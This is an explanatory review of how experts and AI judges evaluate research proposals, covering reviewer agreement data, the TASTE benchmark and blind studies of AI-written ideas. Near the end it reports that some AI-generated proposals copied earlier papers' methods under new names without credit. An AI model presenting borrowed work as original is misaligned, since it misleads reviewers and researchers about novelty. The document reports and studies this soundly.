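# Judging Research Ideas Proposed by AI Systems

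## What is research taste, and why is an untested idea hard to judge?

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results where no rule gives the answer. Supervisors, funders and laboratories depend on it when choosing among projects that nobody has carried out yet. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language, have greatly increased the number of projects to choose from. A research proposal is a written idea that states a problem, a method and a plan for testing it, before any result exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model draft 80 research proposals for each research question, then kept three.

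### One proposal, before any results

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) includes a proposal called "Adaptive Contextual Pruning", written by an AI agent running on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The printed text includes small edits by the researcher who later carried out the idea, such as an extra method for comparison.

When language models write long texts, such as summaries of books, they often include irrelevant or redundant material. The proposal tries to fix this by having the model repeatedly review its source. After every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its summary, the model rates each passage of the source from 1 to 10 for relevance to what it is writing. Passages with low ratings are dropped so that the rest fits within a set length. If the summary later mentions a keyword from a dropped passage, the model decides whether to bring that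 passage back. Researchers would test the method on public collections of long documents, alongside simpler methods such as a window that slides along the text, and measure relevance, conciseness and factual consistency.

A reviewer can check much of this proposal on the day it appears. Anyone can download the document collections, and a literature search will find closely related methods if the reviewer knows what to search for. The reviewer can also estimate roughly how much computation the method needs, since a summary of 1,000 tokens takes about ten rounds of rating. But the whole method depends on a language model's ability to tell which passages it will need, and the reviewer can't find out whether it has that ability by rereading the proposal. The proposal includes a worked test case, but it has bracketed placeholders where the summaries would go.

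Even if the pruning method works, it may not have been worth months of someone's time. Pruning matters most when a model cannot take in a whole document at once, so it becomes less useful as models learn to handle longer texts. Whether an idea sounds good, whether it works and whether it was worth doing are separate questions, and the reviewer has direct evidence only about the first.

Reviewers know that untested ideas are hard to judge. One reviewer called the prospects of "Conceptual Pivot Prompting", another AI-written proposal from the same collection, "pretty hard to predict". The reviewer thought the project would produce a solid paper fit for any conference if the experiments succeeded, but might not produce a paper if the method failed.

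### Problem choice and experimental taste

In machine learning, the usual references on research taste are by Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines taste as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems to work on, and suggests ways to practise it. Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside), describes his methods in a series of posts that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) cites both and uses a broad definition, under which taste guides every open-ended decision in a project. It distinguishes strategic taste, which is used to choose a problem, from tactical taste, which is used to choose how to work on it.

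*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes much the same distinction, and also separates taste from implementation, meaning writing code, fixing it and running the experiments. Someone can be excellent at implementation and still spend a year on an unimportant question.

Problem choice is the part of research taste used to decide which question is worth pursuing. Experimental taste is the part used to decide, once the problem is fixed, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In the pruning example, problem choice is judging whether irrelevant material in long summaries deserves attention at all. Experimental taste is judging whether to try the method first on ten documents or a thousand, and what to conclude if the summaries become more concise but less accurate. Experimental taste is far easier to study, because a single experiment can produce results within hours.

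A rival definition makes taste a kind of foresight. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. If c_t(p) is the number of new citations that a paper p receives in year t after publication, its impact is the sum of the expected values over all years:

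I(p) = E[c_1(p)] + E[c_2(p)] + E[c_3(p)] + …

In practice, the sum covers a finite number of years. By this definition, a judge has good taste if it usually picks the paper with the larger I(p) from two papers of the same field and date. A proposer has good taste if its ideas have a high I(p) on average. The definition for proposers is hard to apply because an idea that nobody has written up has no citations to count.

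Tong and colleagues draw on Hume and Kant to defend the definition. Hume held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Kant treated taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. On this view, citations record a scientific community's joint verdict over time.

The two definitions conflict when a research community is wrong. Olah advises researchers to ask how their community's taste has failed in recent years, and to study why some scientists pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. That advice makes sense only if good taste can differ from popular taste. Under the citation definition, a community can be slow to recognize good work, but its final verdict cannot be wrong, because that verdict determines what counts as good. Olah's definition is more useful for deciding what to fund, but taste in his sense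 is harder to measure.

### What reviewers score

Most studies break the question "is this a good idea?" into criteria. In the work that Si and colleagues built on, reviewers scored each untested idea on four criteria and then gave an overall score:

- Novelty is how far the idea differs from existing work and whether it brings fresh insight.
- Feasibility is whether a team could carry it out with the time, money and data available.
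- Excitement is how much the work would matter to the field. At the top of the scale stands work that would change the field profoundly.
- Expected effectiveness is whether the method will beat established alternatives.

For finished projects, Si and colleagues replaced feasibility on the form with soundness, meaning the technical quality of the method and experiments. They also changed "expected effectiveness" to "effectiveness", because reviewers could now see the results.

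A single idea can receive very different scores on different criteria. "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" received 8.3 out of 10 for feasibility before anyone tried it, but only 6.0 for novelty and 6.0 for expected effectiveness. A method that resembles earlier ones is less novel, but for the same reason it is easier to build and its results are easier to predict. Ambition can also make an idea less feasible. One reviewer was excited by an AI-written proposal called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages, but recruiting them takes time and money.

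Novelty ratings need particular care because they record how new a reviewer says an idea is, and the reviewer may not know that someone has already done it. A reviewer who has missed the relevant paper will, in good faith, score the idea too high.

The criteria for good research also differ between fields. Baig and colleagues study AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and they describe proposals in terms of importance, tractability and novelty. Importance means how much the results would matter for making advanced AI safer, and tractability means how likely a competent two-person team is to finish. They told the model that drafted their proposals that "Novelty has no intrinsic value", but told their human raters to mark down work that merely repeats a well-known public paper. An overall score depends on how much weight each criterion gets, so two reviewers who agree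 on how two ideas score on every criterion can still rank them in opposite orders.

### Late results and differing judges

The first obstacle is time. Olah points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. He also thinks that someone who takes brainstorming seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Si and colleagues studied only new ways of wording instructions to language models, which are relatively quick to test, but each project still took an expert about 100 hours. Baig and colleagues asked for proposals that would occupy two people for four months. Carrying out all 80 drafts for a single question would take 640 person-months, or more than 50 years of one person's work.

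A project's result can also mislead, because a good idea may fail if it is carried out badly. Si and colleagues interviewed and screened their participants to reduce that risk, but nobody can remove it from a single project.

Olah recommends asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, as a quick proxy for months of work. The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy replied that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that people had at first dismissed most of his best work. Olah saw a good deal of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to tell their stories.

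Experts also disagree with each other. Baig and colleagues recorded pairs of AI safety researchers discussing their ratings to find out why they disagreed. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading the proposal or not knowing of earlier work. Others came from different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In other cases, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

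These causes call for different remedies. A second reading corrects a slip, and an experiment can settle a dispute about what will happen, but no experiment can settle how much novelty is worth. In one recorded discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check directly whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, and defended it as a simple, basic first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. After hearing each other's reasons, they agreed to disagree.

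### Five yardsticks

Researchers have tried five ways of finding out whether an idea, or a judge of ideas, is any good.

1. Expert ratings ask experienced researchers to score proposals or to choose between them, as Baig and colleagues did.
2. Execution means carrying out a proposed idea, including the experiments and the write-up, and then judging the finished project, as Si and colleagues did.
3. Short experiments fix a problem in advance and measure how quickly a person or a model makes progress on it by choosing what to try next, which is Jaffe and Sherburn's approach.
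4. Later publications serve as the standard in a time-split test, where a model writes ideas from literature up to a cutoff date and researchers compare them with what scientists published afterwards, as in *IdeaTaste* (2026).
5. AI judges are language models that score or compare research ideas, and Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, test whether such judges can spot an unworkable method before anyone spends time and computing power on it.

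Each measure has a limitation. Expert ratings are available within the hour, but they record preferences. Execution produces real results, but it is slow and expensive. Short experiments produce real results quickly, but they measure only experimental taste because someone else has already chosen the problem. Later publications show what a community chose to pursue, but *IdeaTaste* states that matching those choices does not by itself make an idea better. A direction that everyone neglected may have been a good one. AI judges are the cheapest, but someone has to check them against one of the other four measures.

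### Agreement, validity and reward models

Pairwise agreement is how often two judges prefer the same one of two ideas. In the disagreement over jailbreaks, one researcher ranked the three proposals A, C, B and the other ranked them C, A, B. Both preferred A to B and C to B, but they disagreed about A and C, so they agreed on two of the three pairs, or 67%. Two people who guessed would agree on 50% of pairs on average, so 50% is the baseline for such figures. Many studies use pairs because, as Tong and colleagues argue, comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one when no universal scale exists.

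Agreement between judges limits how accurate they can be on average, but does not show that they are accurate. Suppose two judges agree on 60 of 100 pairs, and each pair has a right answer. On the other 40 pairs, exactly one of them is right. They average 80 correct answers if both are right wherever they agree, but only 20 if they share a prejudice that makes both wrong wherever they agree.

Validity is the correlation between a rating and the quality or outcome it is meant to predict. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the ratings and outcomes rise together in perfect proportion, at 0 a high rating doesn't help predict a better outcome, and below 0 the higher-rated ideas tend to do worse. Validity depends on the outcome, so a rating might predict citations well and experimental success badly. To measure validity fairly, researchers also have to carry out ideas that reviewers disliked,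 because otherwise nobody learns how those ideas would have done. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each participant's chosen topics, so that participants could not pick the ones that looked best.

A reward model learns from preferences to give scores, which developers often use to train another model. Tong and colleagues apply this to research ideas. Their idea-writing model produces a batch of candidates, the reward model compares each candidate with every other, and each candidate's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In a batch of five, an idea that wins three of its four comparisons earns 0.75. Training then makes the idea-writing model more likely to produce ideas like the winners. Si and colleagues suggest a related use, in which a model learns from past experimental results to estimate how well an untested idea would work, so that researchers could rank many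 proposals and carry out only a few. In both cases, the reward model's errors matter more than a single human reviewer's because they shape every later idea; for example, if it gives high scores to fashionable wording, training will produce more of it.

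## How far do experts agree about which ideas are good?

Experts agree far more about which research is weak than about which is best. The clearest evidence comes from conferences and funders whose reviewers judged the same work independently. Conference reviewers read finished papers with results, so their task should be easier than judging an untested proposal.

### Two committees for the same papers

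Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at an experiment they ran in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers on which both committees reached a decision, both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

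The two committees disagreed on 26% of papers, close to the 25% Cortes had predicted. That figure can make the disagreement look smaller than it was. A selective conference rejects most submissions, so two committees will reject many of the same papers however they choose. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report almost the same result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

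| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The random figures assume that each committee accepts papers at random at its usual rate. In 2021 that rate was 22.7%, so two such committees would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. Authors withdrew 118 of the 2021 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 2021 figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%.

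The two committees agreed least about which papers were the best. NeurIPS gives its most highly regarded papers a talk or a "spotlight". One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which was just 8% better than chance. Talks and spotlights also depend on how widely a paper will interest people, which may be more subjective than its quality. Still, Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Picking three proposals out of 80 is far more selective than accepting a quarter of a conference's submissions.

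After the decisions, the chairs showed each committee's senior members the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. They received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. Respondents called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

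In a parallel survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed over which was better about a third of the time.

### Scores and later citations

To find out how much of the inconsistency came from personal opinion, Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + harshness of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

Each review score was modelled as the sum of three parts. The first is shared by everyone who reviews the paper, the second is shared by every paper the reviewer scores, and the third is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Their variances, estimated from about 6,000 scores, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores was therefore opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. In a simulation with this level of subjectivity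 and three reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on about 63% of accepted papers. The real committees agreed on about 50%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points because so few papers were accepted.

Seven years later, they looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had identified poor papers well but had struggled to identify good ones.

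That conclusion is a little too strong. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even when the scores are informative. The rejected papers that could be traced may also differ from the rest. But reviewers did little better when asked more directly whether each paper might have a major impact. For accepted papers, their answers correlated with citations at only 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers and clear papers attract more citations.

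Cortes and Lawrence add that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both simply accepted the papers with the most references.

### Grant reviewers

Grant applications are closer to research proposals because the work has not been done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research largely on the basis of reviewers' scores. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

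Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they listed more weaknesses. But two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses could give very different scores, which surprised the team, Pier said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*.

Other researchers have cited this study as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary, but its design can't support that. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers saw no weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications:

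reliability = variance between applications / (variance between applications + variance between reviewers of the same application)

Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between applications, also equals the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores. If the variance between applications is 1 and the variance between reviewers is 2, reliability is 1/3. Removing all but the best applications might reduce the variance between applications to 0.1 while the variance between reviewers stays at 2. Reliability then drops to 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job.

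Erosheva and colleagues tested this on 2,076 NIH applications of all levels of quality. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. When they kept only the better-scoring two thirds of applications, the estimated reliability fell to about zero. They found the same pattern in 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. So Pier and colleagues' result holds for applications that have already passed a demanding selection, but it is weak evidence about the whole pool.

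Grant reviewers similarly agree more about poor applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise made no difference.

Some funders report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* analysed applications to a European Union research programme and found that reviewers' independent scores were close to each other and to the score they settled on after discussion. This may be partly because most applications were good. When nearly all scores are high, they can be close together even if reviewers disagree about the order.

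The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), falls in between. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. A common standard for good reliability is 0.75. A funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach it if single reviewers were as reliable as earlier studies found.

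### Ten researchers and 135 AI-written proposals

AI safety proposals may be even harder to judge, because many of them depend on guesses about AI systems that do not exist yet. In the TASTE study, Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 proposals written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 research questions. Each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of the researchers, who also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

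The researchers first scored the proposals alone, with 90 minutes for every 15, or six minutes per proposal. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs for another hour and revised their scores. To test a researcher's preferences, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that agreement reached through discussion within a pair did not count.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
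|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by guessing. After discussion, overall agreement fell slightly. It rose only where a researcher felt sure, from 53% to 68%, which is the result Baig and colleagues emphasize. The 68% comes from just 58 comparisons, so chance alone could move it by about 12 percentage points either way.

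Discussion still seems to have helped more than averaging scores would have. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's first scores with those of their discussion partner, agreement was 57%, no better than before. Averaging only halves the effect of a misreading that a conversation could correct.

Low agreement can also hide real differences in quality. In a separate comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred proposals from Baig and colleagues' system to paraphrased human proposals about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they might have produced the same result even if one set of proposals had been clearly better.

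### How filtering raised agreement to 77%

Baig and colleagues wanted pairs of proposals with a clear winner for their benchmark (a fixed test for AI models). They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, they had 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

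Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each proposal from different people and compared the two. They think this method slightly underestimates agreement, because people use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% on the pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

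Filtering keeps the pairs that are easy to judge. The benchmark contains about 1% of the 9,045 possible pairs of the 135 proposals, chosen because someone was sure of the answer and saw a large gap. A research manager choosing among several decent proposals mostly has to compare pairs from the other 99%. Baig and colleagues used the same researchers' agreement both to check their filters and to estimate the final figure, so that figure may be too high. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and agreement without them is about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

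Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking is not very reliable. Only Fable 5 was statistically above chance, and only narrowly.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller than the difference between 60% and 77%. Without the four frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. The researchers' preferred answers also came from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone. Fable 5 did better with more computation, scoring 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest.

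Several of the models' errors were systematic:

- Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to reduce the effect.
- Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although their instructions told them to ignore this. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of pairs from different questions, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised five models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points on average.
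- Models preferred proposals that they considered important, but their ratings of importance barely predicted what the researchers liked. Their ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, yet had almost no connection with the models' own choices.

So the models could often recognize a quality that the researchers valued, but did not use it when choosing.

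### Mistakes, forecasts and values

Baig and colleagues used a model, Fable 5, to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause, so the share for each cause is approximate.

About a third of the disagreements came from mistakes or misunderstandings. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6%, both found the text confusing; and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work.

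Another 23% of the disagreements arose because the researchers made different forecasts, which they can usually check only after someone has done part of the project. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. A laboratory can reduce disagreements of this kind only by choosing the weights and telling its reviewers what they are. A few of the remaining disagreements were about how closely a proposal had to answer its question.

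Replacing particular reviewers would probably not reduce disagreement much. In the Norwegian data, Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits and 24.1% to the application itself. More than half remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

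### What a panel's top choice is worth

Even modest agreement can be useful when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose two raters' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at c. For two ideas picked at random, the chance that both raters prefer the same one is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

If the correlation c between two reviewers is 0, they agree 50% of the time, and if c is 1, they agree 100% of the time. Bao and colleagues measured 61% agreement among reviewers of research ideas, which gives arcsin(c) = 0.11π, so c is about 0.34. This happens to match the reliability of a single NIH reviewer in Erosheva and colleagues' data. The NeurIPS figures are similar, since a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 between committees of three corresponds to about 0.3 between two individual reviewers.

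Now split each score into two parts: a shared verdict, which is what a very large panel of such raters would say on average, and a private opinion that differs from rater to rater. If the variance of a score is 1, the shared verdict accounts for c of it. One rater's score therefore correlates with the shared verdict at √c, or 0.58. Averaging k raters leaves the shared verdict unchanged and divides the variance of the private opinions by k, so the correlation becomes

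√(kc / (1 + (k − 1)c))

For four raters, this is 0.82.

In a group of 100 ideas, the best idea by the shared verdict lies about 2.5 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation is the typical distance from the average. Raters' judgments match the shared verdict only imperfectly, so they will often pick a different idea. Their top choice is expected to lie 2.5 × 0.58, or 1.5, standard deviations above average if one rater chooses, and 2.5 × 0.82, or 2.1, if four do. An idea at 1.5 is better than about 93% of the others, and one at 2.1 is better than about 98%.

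| Pairwise agreement | Correlation between two raters | Top choice of one rater | Top choice of four raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 61% | 0.34 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations above average. The first row uses the agreement among Baig and colleagues' researchers before discussion. The last row assumes that the 77% agreement from their filtered pairs holds for all pairs, which it does not. Extra raters help most when agreement is low. At 61%, four raters already achieve most of what a panel of any size could.

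These numbers are an upper limit on how good the chosen idea is likely to be, because averaging removes only the opinions that differ between raters. If all four raters overrate proposals on a fashionable subject, their average will be too high, and adding a fifth rater with the same preference will make the panel more confident in it. Misreadings are more likely to cancel out because different people misread different things.

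The shared verdict is also only an opinion about the idea. If it correlates at 0.3 with how well projects turn out, the results of the top choice of four raters are expected to be about 0.6 standard deviations above average (2.1 × 0.3). The true correlation could be lower. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review that describes grant peer review as at best a weak predictor of later performance.

The ceiling applies to typical raters. A researcher with unusual insight could judge ideas better than the consensus, but agreement data can't reveal who that is, because original and eccentric judgements both appear as disagreement with other raters.

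In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a model and entered the two they liked best in the selection of projects for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The selectors, who did not know that a model had written the two proposals, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. The competing proposals came from full-time researchers, so the low ranks may reflect stronger competition as well as disagreement between judges.

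### Drawing lots among the finalists

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder could have them eliminate the weaker proposals and then choose at random among the rest. Pier and her co-authors recommend this approach, called a modified lottery, in *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

This keeps the part of the job that reviewers do fairly well and drops the part where their choices are close to arbitrary. It could also save them hours of arguing over tiny differences in score.

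A lottery also limits the damage from prejudices that reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are bound to make errors, inconsistent errors may be better, because consistent ones shut out the same kind of paper every time. In a lottery, an unfashionable proposal that survives the first stage has the same chance as a fashionable one. The funder can also check whether finalists with lower scores do worse, because it funds some of them.

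The main argument against lotteries is that reviewers may be able to rank the finalists. Erosheva and colleagues note that NIH reviewers score each application against the full range of possible applications, which may not encourage fine distinctions among the best ones. They suggest a second stage in which reviewers concentrate on the best applications, perhaps by comparing them directly. If that works, a lottery would discard useful information.

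The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much is lost by drawing at random from the top proposals. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, money for five and four raters per proposal, with 61% agreement between raters. If it funds the five with the highest average scores, their expected average is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on the shared verdict. Drawing five at random from the top ten lowers this to 1.4, and drawing them from the top twenty lowers it to 1.1. If the shared verdict correlates at only 0.3 with results, the expected advantages in results are about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. The real loss may be smaller still, because the calculation assumes that raters can tell good proposals apart as well as they can bad ones.

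A lottery also cannot help an idea that reviewers reject at the first stage, before the draw, such as an original proposal that most of them misunderstand.

A lottery therefore makes most sense when a few proposals are nearly tied. Raters can help identify these near-ties. Baig and colleagues let their researchers mark two proposals as roughly equal, and told them that a few confident preferences were more useful than forced choices between proposals they could not rank.

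## How do experts rate ideas proposed by AI?

Even when reviewers often disagree about individual ideas, their ratings can show a difference between two large groups of ideas, because their differences of opinion average out. Since 2024, several teams have used expert ratings this way to study ideas written by AI. Their results depend on what they asked the experts to do and which models wrote the ideas.

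### The first large blind comparison

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison in which reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a proposal. They recruited researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, through online groups and at a conference. Forty-nine experts wrote one proposal each for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated, and 79 experts reviewed proposals for $25 a review. Some did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea.

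Every proposal described a new way of prompting language models and addressed one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy. Each writer chose a topic, and the team matched every human proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic. Otherwise, differences in scores might have reflected only reviewers' preferences for certain topics.

The AI proposals came from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. It worked in four steps:

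1. The agent searched an academic database for up to 120 papers on the topic and ranked them by relevance.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, with a random ten of the best papers in view each time.
3. A program removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 ideas.
4. The agent expanded these into full proposals and ran a five-round tournament, in which it compared proposals with similar records and gave the winner of each pair a point.

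To check the tournament judge, Si and colleagues gave it pairs of real conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected. It picked the accepted one 71% of the time. They still did not fully trust it, so the first author also chose 49 AI proposals by hand. Only 17 of these were among the agent's top choices.

Writing style could have revealed which proposals came from AI, so the people and the AI agent filled in the same template, and a language model rewrote every proposal in one style. The first author then checked that the human ideas hadn't changed. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, and the extra detail may have impressed some reviewers.

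The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea. These are the average scores per idea, from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the agent | AI ideas, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the ideas the agent chose itself scored clearly higher than human-written ideas only on novelty. The AI ideas picked by hand also scored higher on excitement. The lead in novelty held when Si and colleagues counted each review separately and when they compared only scores from the same reviewer.

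The AI ideas had a moderate lead over the human ideas. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Si and colleagues report, a random idea from those the AI agent chose would score higher than a random human idea about 66% of the time on novelty and about 53% of the time overall.

The AI ideas had also been selected more heavily than the human ones. The agent ranked each AI idea among the best of about 200. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of all the ideas they had worked on. So the study compared a model's selected ideas with experts' ordinary ones. That is a fair comparison for a laboratory deciding whether to use such an agent, but it does not show that the model could match an expert's best idea.

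Agreement among the reviewers was low. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and tested whether one half could tell which ideas the other half had put in the top and bottom quarters. It could 56% of the time. The same test gives 66% for NeurIPS 2021 papers and 72% for ICLR 2024 papers about language models. The reviewers in Si's study judged ideas without results, which probably explains much of the gap. Other researchers later carried out many of the ideas, which tested them better than more reviews could.

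### Copied ideas that look new

Reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to an earlier paper to explain why an idea was not new, though nobody had told them to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that each AI-written document copied earlier work and to look for the source. The experts knew that AI had written everything they read, so this study was not blind.

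The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with Si and colleagues' published code, again using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four were sample proposals from Si and colleagues' paper, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes whole papers. The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the work was completely original, a 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit, and a 5 meant that every part of the method matched a part of one or two existing papers. Gupta and Pruthi treated scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check.

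Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Another six documents had scores of 4 or 5 that Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm because some authors did not reply. Including these would bring the total to 36%. The experts called only two of the 50 documents completely original.

One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which Si and colleagues had published as a sample of the agent's work. It proposes a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Each step matches one in a 2023 paper, *Generating with Confidence*, but has a different name. For example, the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the blind study had not noticed that the steps matched.

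These findings weaken the case that AI ideas were more novel, but they do not overturn it. If 24% of the AI ideas in the blind study were copies that received the average novelty score of 5.62 but deserved a 2, correcting their scores would lower the AI average to 4.75, just under the human average of 4.86. But some human ideas may also have repeated earlier work. If more than about 4% of the human ideas needed the same correction, the AI average would again be higher. Nobody knows how many did, because Gupta and Pruthi did not give their experts any human proposals to check.

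Telling experts to presume plagiarism could also lead them to find too much of it. In four cases, the source paper's authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more, and Gupta and Pruthi's figures already include these corrections. A score of 4 is harder to interpret than a 5, because plenty of respected research combines methods from two or three papers, though researchers are expected to cite them.

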